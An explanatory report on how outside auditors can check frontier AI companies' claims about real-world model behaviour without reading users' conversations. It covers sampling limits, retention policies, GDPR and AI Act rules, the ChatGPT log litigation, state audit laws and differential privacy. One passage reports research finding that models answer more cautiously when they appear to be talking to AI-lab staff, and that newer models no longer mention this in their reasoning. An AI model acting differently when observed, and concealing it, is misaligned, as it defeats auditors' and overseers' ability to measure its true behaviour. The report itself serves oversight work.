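# Privacy-preserving methods for third-party verification of frontier AI models' behaviour

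## What an outside auditor has to check, and why user records stand in the way

In third-party verification, an auditor from outside the company that built an AI model checks the company's claims about how the model behaves. For many claims, the auditor can use the company's own documents or run new tests on the model. Claims about real use are harder to check because the evidence is in users' private conversations with the model, which privacy law discourages companies from keeping or sharing. Researchers have therefore proposed statistical, cryptographic and hardware methods that would let an auditor check these claims against the conversations without reading them.

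Most of the demand for such checks concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. They argue that public disclosure cannot settle whether such a system is safe, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They note that companies in other industries already show confidential material to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under agreed terms. The comparison is limited because a company can decide to open its own accounts, whereas a conversation log, the stored record of what users sent to a model and what it answered, contains many other people's confidential information.

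### Why tests before release are not enough

Deployment behaviour is what a model does with real users after release, rather than in tests before release. A hypothetical company might say that its model gave serious help with a cyberattack in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its 10 million monthly conversations, or fewer than 100 a month.

Suppose that before release the company's testers had written 10,000 prompts (a prompt is what the user sends) that perfectly resembled real traffic, and that the model gave serious help at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The testers would have had about a 10% chance of seeing it happen even once. In practice, testers ask for attack code outright, in many wordings, rather than imitating ordinary traffic. This is a good way to find out what a model can do in the wrong hands, and *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) considers audits before deployment particularly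 necessary for certain rare or high-risk scenarios. But how often a model gives such help depends on its users as much as on the model, so nobody can measure it before there are users. Targeted tests also find only what somebody thought to target. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged when it introduced a tool for studying real use that evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) rely on knowing in advance what to look for.

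Some misuse does not show in any single request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards or coordinate across several accounts. If an attacker spreads the work over forty conversations, perhaps none of them contains serious help, and the imaginary company can truthfully report a figure of zero while the attack goes ahead. The auditor therefore has to establish what the company is counting before checking the count.

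Companies also change their models after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that these adjustments, along with changes to the surrounding software and shifts in how people use the model, may make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want continuous automated monitoring alongside slower reviews of things like governance.

There is also some evidence that models respond differently to testers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was apparently talking to. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person was an employee of an AI lab. The effects were small on average, so test results still have some value. But the adjustment is now harder to spot, because newer models no longer mention in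 their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need some way to sample a model's behaviour when nothing signals to it that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts the value of having people evaluate randomly sampled interactions, because this does not reveal new problems before they happen. The two seem to have different tasks in mind. Steinhardt's objection matters to anyone deciding whether to release the next model, but the imaginary company's claim is about last month, and only the conversations from that month can confirm it.

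### Why the auditor cannot simply read a sample

The most obvious check is to read a random sample of conversations. If an auditor reads *n* conversations and finds nothing bad, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad conversations is below roughly 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would therefore have to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a bad one. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, and nearly all of the conversations would be the private business of people who did nothing wrong. Even an honest company might not pass. If there were 50 bad conversations in total, half the company's own limit, a sample of that size would still have about a four in five chance of including at least one, and the auditor would then need a larger sample.

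A classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) can do the reading instead, but when real cases are this rare, its false alarms far outnumber them. If it flags 1 in every 1,000 innocent conversations, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a month and fewer than 100 true ones. Someone then has to read the flagged conversations or measure the classifier's error rate very precisely, which also requires conversations that a human has read.

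The closest that outsiders have publicly come to this kind of access is a pilot in 2026. Anthropic let three research groups put their own questions to roughly 250,000 conversations each through its analysis tool, and believed that no outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's usage data before. None of the three was counting misuse. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* sets out the division of labour: the researchers wrote the questions and interpreted the results, while Anthropic held the data, ran the analysis and reviewed every output, and no researcher saw a raw transcript. Even if a group had looked for help with cyberattacks and found none, a clean sample of 250,000 would have left room for a rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, slightly too high to confirm the imaginary company's figure. Anthropic also left out all data from its Team, Enterprise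 and API customers. (An API is the interface through which a business's own software sends requests to a model.)

### What companies keep

All of this assumes there is a log to sample from. Retention means that a provider stores prompts and answers after processing a request, usually for a fixed period. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to do so.

The promise has exceptions that differ between companies. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible API customers, but the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and it keeps images flagged as such for manual review even under ZDR. According to The Next Web, ZDR has never covered ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, as it stood in December 2026, also excludes the company's consumer plans. Some features are excluded too. For example, when a customer with a ZDR contract submits requests in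 bulk, data stays on Anthropic's systems for 29 days. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a session, the company may keep the session's contents for up to two years. Anthropic also requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models unless the customer has a special arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's plans.

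Suppose that 3 million of the imaginary company's 10 million conversations ran under ZDR. The company can classify and count them as they happen, but it keeps only those its own filter flagged, so the auditor can recount almost none of them. The auditor can examine what the filter caught but has no way to look for missed conversations that could disprove the company's claim.

### Four parties and their secrets

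The logs contain users' words, which users may want to hide from the company's staff, the auditor, the public and sometimes their own employer. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, who built Anthropic's analysis tool, wrote that providers could in theory learn how people use their models from user data, but that privacy concerns and practical challenges have made the data difficult to analyse.

The business customer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the model in its work or builds it into a product. It wants to keep its material from the AI company as well as from the auditor and competitors. According to OpenAI, this material includes financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research. OpenAI also reports that for many organisations a retention requirement conflicts with their security obligations or with commitments to the people they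 serve, though it was promoting an alternative to retention when it wrote this. Still, a hospital that has promised its patients confidentiality can hardly agree to let an unknown auditor read the patients' questions.

The AI company hides the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its answers), its training methods and the details of its safeguards from rivals and attackers, and to some extent from the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It also announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*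 (2026) lists customer data among them.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot with METR and three other organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so this work does not start with customers' conversations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standard yet exists for what embedded evaluators should see.

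A company may also want to withhold a number just because it is embarrassing. Anthropic's chief executive has ruled out redacting findings for being unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, remains wary, and told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

The auditor has secrets too, chiefly its test questions and scoring rules, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass. OpenAI has given outside testers zero data retention "where needed", so that it doesn't store their prompts. An auditor who holds other people's data also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned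 by someone else (part 1)* makes the general point that it is almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenMined has a stake in this argument because it develops software for remote audits. Financial auditors routinely work under such agreements, but an agreement can't undo the leak of a user's conversation.

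### Hiding the users' words and hiding the weights

A method that protects a model's weights may do nothing to protect users' words, and vice versa, though people often discuss the two as one privacy problem. The AI company already has the weights, so protecting them means keeping them from the auditor and other outsiders, whereas protecting a user's words may mean keeping them from the company itself. Zero data retention keeps prompts off the company's disks but does nothing to protect the weights. Conversely, a company might prove that a secret model gave a certain answer to a certain prompt without revealing any of the weights, while still letting the auditor read both the prompt and the answer.

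Access to the weights and access to the logs also support different conclusions. Without the logs, an auditor can test a copy of the weights for months and still not learn how often last month's users got help with an attack. An auditor who has only the logs cannot tell whether the answers in them came from that model.

### Five questions for any method

If the imaginary company offers the auditor technical evidence for its figure, the value of that evidence depends on the answers to five questions.

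1. Are the records complete? If the company deletes forty bad conversations before the count begins, a flawless count of the rest will still give the wrong answer. The same goes for a product that nobody connected to the logging system, and for traffic under ZDR.

2. Did they come from the model actually served? A company could fill the log with answers from a more cautious version, or update the model in mid-month and present two weeks of records as four.

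3. Did the computation run as stated? Someone has to define "serious help" and write a program that applies the definition. The auditor may approve a strict program and receive the output of a lax one.

4. What does the result reveal about individuals? A single total over 10 million conversations gives away next to nothing. A breakdown by customer might show one bad conversation at a firm with three employees. Totals can also leak in combination: the figure for all customers, minus the figure for all customers but one, is the figure for that one.

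5. Whom must the auditor still trust? It might be the maker of a chip, the engineer who wrote the logging software, or a second organisation that has promised not to collude with the first. Brundage and colleagues judge that the strongest audits, which could rule out material deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

### The families of methods

Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into it. A commitment is a short code that fixes a file or model at a given time without revealing it, so that others can detect later changes. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated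 part of a computer that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It usually comes with remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program running inside. With automated summaries, which Anthropic's pilot used, an AI model reads the conversations inside the company, and outsiders receive only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations.

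## What privacy and AI law require about keeping and sharing records

No general law in the European Union or the United States forbids AI companies from keeping their users' conversations. But EU law requires a reason and a time limit for keeping them, and it is much stricter about sensitive information. Promises to keep nothing usually come from contracts.

### What the GDPR lets a company keep

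The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Storing such data counts as processing it, so a company needs a legal ground to keep a conversation as well as to read it. That ground could be the user's consent, or a legitimate interest that the user's own interests do not outweigh. A company could plausibly argue that checking for misuse is a legitimate interest.

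Data minimisation allows the company to process only the personal data it needs for a purpose it has specified. Storage limitation allows it to keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed number of days. The imaginary company could reasonably argue for keeping each month's conversations for 60 days so that an auditor could recount the bad ones, but it would have a very weak case for keeping them indefinitely in case someone had questions years later. Minimisation probably also gets stricter as technology improves, because once an auditor can check a figure without readable conversations, the company can hardly claim that it needs to hand them over.

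Users can demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. An honest company's logs may therefore lose records over time, so an auditor can't treat every gap as a sign of cheating. An attacker can also ask for erasure, though the company might have grounds to refuse.

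The GDPR also prohibits processing special categories of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. People volunteer this information to chatbots, often about somebody else. If a user describes their mother's diagnosis, the mother has not consented, even if the user agreed to the company's terms. A random sample of conversations will contain such data, and the company can't remove it without first processing it.

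When a business customer such as a hospital uses a model through an API, it is usually the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the personal data. The AI company is usually the processor and may handle the data only on the hospital's instructions, so it can't decide on its own to show the hospital's conversations to an auditor. The GDPR lets the hospital send an auditor to the AI company, but that audit covers how the company handles data, not how the model behaves.

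### What the AI Act adds

Article 12 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, such as hiring or education, so a general chatbot does not fall under these articles just because it is powerful.

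Even where the duty applies, the logs may not contain what an auditor wants. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but generally not the full text of every exchange. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, notes that business software often logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but not which model version produced the answer.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the regulation postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. For uses such as employment and education, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jack Solutions' account of the text the EU institutions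 agreed before its adoption.

The amended Act leaves the GDPR in place, with narrow exceptions, including one for detecting and correcting bias. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which is special-category data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, justifies the extension on the ground that these other systems can also discriminate, for example when scoring applications for public permits. The permission already applies in December 2026, but it does not require anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. National Law Review reported that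 the EU's data-protection authorities had asked in January for the processing to remain "strictly necessary", and the final text uses those words.

The conditions, which appear in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), make outside verification harder. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, so an auditor who arrives later may have no data to check. It must also not transmit the data to other parties or give them access to it. A company could therefore measure whether its model gives worse answers to people with a disability and publish the result, but not be allowed to show an auditor the underlying records. An auditor working under the company's instructions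 might argue that it isn't an "other party", but the Article does not define the term.

The permission thus creates a legal reason to want methods that check a calculation without exposing the data. It is unclear whether all of them would comply. In secure multi-party computation, for example, the company may send the auditor scrambled fragments of the sensitive records. This seems to count as transmission, unless the fragments are no longer personal data once they reach the auditor.

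The Omnibus on AI did not settle that question, and the best guidance on it comes from a court. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as Agent Liability EU describes, but they were not part of this regulation.

### When coded records are personal data

Pseudonymised data are records in which codes replace names and somebody keeps the key that links the codes to the names. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice decided how to treat such records when the recipient doesn't have the key, in EDPS v SRB, a case involving an auditing firm.

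After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to Deloitte, which it had hired to carry out a valuation. The SRB had replaced the commenters' names with random codes that only it could link back to them, according to the German data-protection site datenschutz notizen. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set aside that judgment and sent the case back.

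The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) contains three findings that matter here:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS did not have to analyse each comment's content, purpose and effects to establish the link.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal data for that recipient.
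- The SRB's duty to inform people about the transfer depended on its own position when it collected the data. It had to tell them even if Deloitte could never have worked out who they were.

The Court was interpreting the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way that regulation does. The case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB* calls the Court's approach "relative" because the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another.

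The judgment did not concern AI conversations, so its consequences for an auditor of the imaginary company must be inferred. Suppose first that the auditor receives conversations with codes in place of account names. The codes may do little to hide who the users are, because users identify themselves in the text. They paste in CVs and medical letters, or mention that they are the only vet on a particular island. If the auditor could reasonably work out who they are, the records are personal data for the auditor too. The auditor then needs a legal ground for holding them and has to honour users' rights.

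Encrypted records are safer because an auditor who has no key, and no realistic way of getting one, probably does not hold personal data. The same reasoning could apply to the fragments in secure multi-party computation, but less strongly if the parties could easily pool their fragments and rebuild the originals. A single total for all users is almost certainly not personal data in anyone's hands, but a count for a very small customer might be.

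In each case the company still has the originals, so it needs a legal ground for coding, encrypting or counting them, however little the auditor receives. The third finding also suggests that a company planning to give an auditor coded records should tell users so when it collects their conversations. Adding auditors to the privacy notice just before the audit would be too late for conversations already in the log.

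### The ChatGPT logs in court

A copyright case in New York has tested how reliable a promise to delete records is. The New York Times and other news publishers sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on their articles, and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the model sometimes reproduced their work.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to the news report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, the order had no end date, covered deleted and temporary chats, and was issued within days of the publishers' request. OpenAI objected that it would have to abandon long-standing privacy norms. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data as part of a legal process.

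OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, though it still had to keep some of the data it had already preserved. OpenAI says the order never applied to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to sharing them. On 7 November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that these were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and that business and API customers were not affected. Law360 quotes the judge's view that existing court orders and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification" protected users adequately. OpenAI formally objected on 24 November. In early December Judge Wang refused to reconsider, finding that the company had raised no new facts,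 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Judge Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

For about four and a half months, the preservation order overrode deletions by users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had reason to expect their chats to be erased. The second order's sample ended months before the preservation order began, so it presumably consisted mostly of chats that users had never deleted. A court order can therefore override a promise to delete data. Zero data retention was more reliable because it left no stored copy to preserve.

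The production order also resembles what an auditor would want. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that OpenAI offered to search its logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the court rejected this. An auditor has the same reason to prefer a random sample to the results of the company's own search. The 20 million logs were more than 60 times the 300,000 conversations needed to test the imaginary company's claim, though they were a small part of the "tens of billions" that OpenAI stores, a figure from the ruling cited in Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The publishers got them because a court can compel disclosure and punish misuse, with confidentiality rules that include restricting material to lawyers. An auditor who is there only at a company's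 invitation has no comparable power.

### Prohibitions, conditions and contract terms

The table applies these rules to the imaginary company and its European users. The general rules are settled, but their application to these examples is an inference.

| What the company does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Keeps ordinary conversations for 60 days for a misuse audit | Lawful with a legal ground, a stated purpose and a time limit |
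| Keeps every conversation indefinitely in case it proves useful | Prohibited by storage limitation |
| Keeps a conversation after a valid erasure request | Prohibited unless an exception applies, such as a legal claim |
| Uses health details to test the model for bias | Prohibited by default, but lawful if it meets Article 4a's conditions or another exception applies |
| Relies on Article 4a and shows those details to an outside auditor | Prohibited if the auditor counts as another party |
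| Keeps a hospital's prompts despite a zero-retention contract | Breach of contract, and probably of the GDPR's rule that a processor follow instructions |

The last row matters most for the 3 million conversations that the imaginary company handles under ZDR. No general statute made them unavailable to the auditor. The hospital could agree to 30 days' retention, although its duties to patients may make it unwilling. The auditor's lack of access is therefore partly a commercial choice, and customers and AI companies could negotiate terms that let the auditor see more.

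The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. California's consumer privacy law comes closest to the GDPR's storage limitation rule. It likewise allows businesses to keep personal information, but only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed.

### Whether audit laws open the logs

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

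Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its published safety framework, which concerns catastrophic risks, and gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary". The audit provision does not mention users' conversations. It lets the company forbid copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read material on its premises, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but does not include users' privacy among these reasons.

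An auditor could argue that logs are sometimes "reasonably necessary", because the Act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company published a figure for how often its model gave expert help with biological weapons, an auditor would find it hard to check without evidence from the model's use. The argument is weaker for the imaginary company's claim, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight but does not mention help given to a human attacker. Even if the argument succeeded, privacy law would still apply, and the auditor could not get conversations that the company never stored.

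Other states have gone less far. The California Governor's Office (2025) says that SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier law, set up incident reporting and protects whistleblowers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act very similar to the Illinois law apart from its audit requirement. In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. SB 813, whose text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028, but does not require any developer to hire one and grants no access to data. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits that the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Virginia has so far only ordered a study of licensing, the Transparency Coalition's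 *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports.

At the federal level, the law firm Mintz (2026) says Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for models before release, when there are no customer conversations to examine. Two days later, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would require third-party audits. ML Strategies, a consultancy, notes that the draft would also impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which might displace the Illinois requirement.

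A narrow audit mandate can also fail to achieve its purpose. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit, cites New York City's 2021 law on auditing AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, an Illinois auditor could certify that a company follows its published framework without learning how its model behaved in any conversation.

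The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors broader access, requiring very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor "all relevant data". The Omnibus makes these audits part of the starting point for assessing an AI system that is embedded in such a service or qualifies as one itself. However, the audits check compliance with the Digital Services Act, and only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be subject to them.

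## What differential privacy guarantees and what it costs an auditor

Removing names does little to disguise a conversation, so a company might publish statistics instead. A single total over all users reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but an auditor may want many totals about overlapping groups, which can together reveal information about individuals.

### How totals give people away

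Suppose that a firm with four employees, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, uses the imaginary company's model. The company publishes how many people in each group had a harmful conversation:

- Lawyers (Ana and Ben): 1
- London office (Ben and Cleo): 1
- Part-time staff (Ana, Cleo and Dev): 2

You can't tell from any single count whether a particular person had a harmful conversation, but you can by combining them. If Ben had one, then Ana and Cleo did not, and the part-time count could be at most 1. The reported count is higher, so Ben had none. It follows that Ana and Cleo each had at least one and Dev had none. Anyone who knows the firm can work this out.

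In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that blurring the counts fails as a defence if there are enough of them. Suppose each person has a secret yes or no, and an attacker can get a blurred count of the yeses in every possible group, with an error of at most *E*. The attacker tries every possible list of secrets and keeps one that fits all the blurred counts to within *E*. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that this list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. If it were wrong about more than 4*E*, over 2*E* of the mistakes would go in the same direction, for example a no in place of a yes. For the group made up of exactly those people, the list's count would differ from the true count by more than 2*E*. That is impossible, because both are within *E* of the blurred count. With 1,000 people and errors of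 up to 50, the attacker gets at least 800 secrets right.

This attack takes 2^*n* counts, which nobody could publish for 1,000 people. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, in which the number of random counts only has to grow in proportion to *n*, provided the errors are well below the square root of *n*. For a business customer with 1,000 employees, the errors would have to be well below about 32. An annual audit with thirty figures would provide far too few counts for the attack, but a tool that let auditors ask unlimited questions might provide enough. The US Census Bureau was concerned enough about the threat to attack its own 2010 tables.

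Preventing reconstruction does not guarantee privacy either. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a company could discard the data of a random half of the people and compute every statistic from the rest. No attacker could then reconstruct most of the secrets, but the statistics might reveal everything about the people whose data remained.

### The definition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a limit that holds whatever the attacker already knows. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into a published result. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

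Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The probability can change by up to about 11% when epsilon is 0.1, by up to a factor of 2.7 when it is 1, and by up to a factor of 22,000 when it is 10.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular user had a harmful conversation. Seeing a count published at epsilon 1 can raise that estimate to at most 73%, even if they know about every other conversation in the log. At epsilon 0.1, it can rise only to about 52%.

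*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, reports a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems have used values up to 20, and the draft treats the right setting as an open question. When NIST announced the final guidelines, it called differential privacy relatively mature but said a lack of standards made it harder to use well.

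The guarantee doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions about individuals from general facts. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a study links smoking to lung disease, and someone who knows that Alice smokes concludes that she is at high risk, which they would have done whether or not she took part in the study. Similarly, if an audit found that most users from a certain hacking forum asked for attack code, suspicion would fall on every member, including those who had never used the model.

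### Adding noise to a count

The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise to the true answer. The amount of noise depends on the statistic's sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change it. If each person has one conversation, the sensitivity of a count of harmful conversations is 1.

The Laplace mechanism draws the noise *y* from a distribution that is centred on zero and has density

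(1/2λ) × e^(−|*y*|/λ)

The scale of the noise is λ, and its standard deviation is √2 × λ. Suppose the true count is 100 with a certain conversation and 99 without it. The density at any published figure *t* is proportional to e^(−|*t* − 100|/λ) in the first case and e^(−|*t* − 99|/λ) in the second. The distances from *t* to 100 and to 99 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^(1/λ). Setting λ to 1/ε makes this factor e^ε, as the definition requires. The same argument works for other statistics if λ is the sensitivity divided by ε.

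The dataset's size doesn't appear in this formula, so a count over 10 million conversations needs no more noise than a count over 100. Suppose the imaginary company's model had 100 harmful conversations last month, exactly the limit in its claim. At epsilon 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the published figure is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. An auditor would hardly notice this error, because chance alone would move a count of 100 by about 10 from one month to the next, and the classifier described earlier would raise 10,000 false alarms.

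### Protecting one conversation or one user

So far the noise hides only one conversation. A user who had 40 harmful conversations would move the count by 40, which stands out against noise of 1.4. The guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of records from the same person, so for 40 conversations at epsilon 1 the factor is e^40, which is no protection. Near and Darais argue that the choice between protecting single conversations and protecting whole users often matters more than epsilon, and they recommend protecting users by default.

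To protect all of a user's conversations, the company has to cap how many it counts for each user. With a cap of 50, the sensitivity is 50 and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 71. For the auditor to be 95% confident that the true count is below 100, the published figure has to be below about −15, which is possible because noisy counts can be negative. Even a company with no harmful conversations would get such a low figure only 37% of the time. When the noise protected only one conversation, any figure below about 98 would have been enough.

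A lower cap reduces the noise, but it can also undercount harmful conversations. With a cap of 5, the standard deviation is only 7, but if two attackers had 50 harmful conversations each, the company would count 10 instead of 100. A cap can only lower the count, which favours the company, so the auditor should ask how many users reached it.

It would often be better to count the users who had at least one harmful conversation. Each user can change that count by at most 1, so noise of 1.4 protects all of a user's conversations. The auditor would learn how many people got help but not how often, so this count could not confirm the company's claim as worded. Both methods also require someone to track which conversations belong to the same user for the whole month, which is awkward under zero data retention.

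Protecting a whole business customer takes even more noise. To hide everything about a hospital with 40,000 conversations, the company would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 57,000.

### Many counts and repeated releases

A single total doesn't show the auditor where the harm occurs. Suppose the company splits its 100 harmful conversations into 200 cells, by 20 types of attack and 10 regions. Each conversation belongs to exactly one cell, so removing it changes only that cell's count, by 1. Dwork and colleagues show that each cell therefore needs no more noise than the single total did. But the average cell has a true count of 0.5, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. By chance, about five cells will show at least 3 more harmful conversations than occurred. The auditor can add up the cells, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 20.

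If the company replaces negative counts with zeros, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the table's total can become less accurate because the errors no longer cancel out. If the true count in all 200 cells were zero, the altered table would add up to about 100 harmful conversations on average, enough to make a company with none fail.

When the same data go into several releases, their epsilons add up, which is called composition. If the 200 counts overlapped so that one conversation could appear in all of them, the company would have to give each count 1/200 of the budget, and the noise in each would have a standard deviation of about 283. The rule also covers questions that depend on earlier answers, as long as the company stops answering when the budget runs out. An auditor who notices an odd figure therefore uses up some of the budget with every follow-up question, and may exhaust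 it before asking the most important one. Epsilons also add up across organisations. If two AI companies each publish statistics at epsilon 1, a person who uses both has a combined epsilon of 2.

Suppose that the company publishes its total every week. If the noise protects one conversation, weekly publication requires no extra noise, because each conversation takes place in only one week. If it protects a user, the weekly epsilons add up, so at epsilon 1 per week a regular user has a total of 52 after a year. To keep the year's total at 1, with a cap of 50 conversations a week, the company would need to add noise of about 3,700 to each weekly count, when the true count would be about 23.

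| Release, with a total epsilon of 1 | True count | Noise protecting one conversation | Noise protecting one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monthly total | 100 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Each of 200 separate cells | 0.5 on average | 1.4 | 71 |
| The 200 cells added together | 100 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Each weekly total, for a year | about 23 | 1.4 | 3,700 |

The noise columns give standard deviations. The user's cap is 50 conversations a month in the first three rows and 50 a week in the last.

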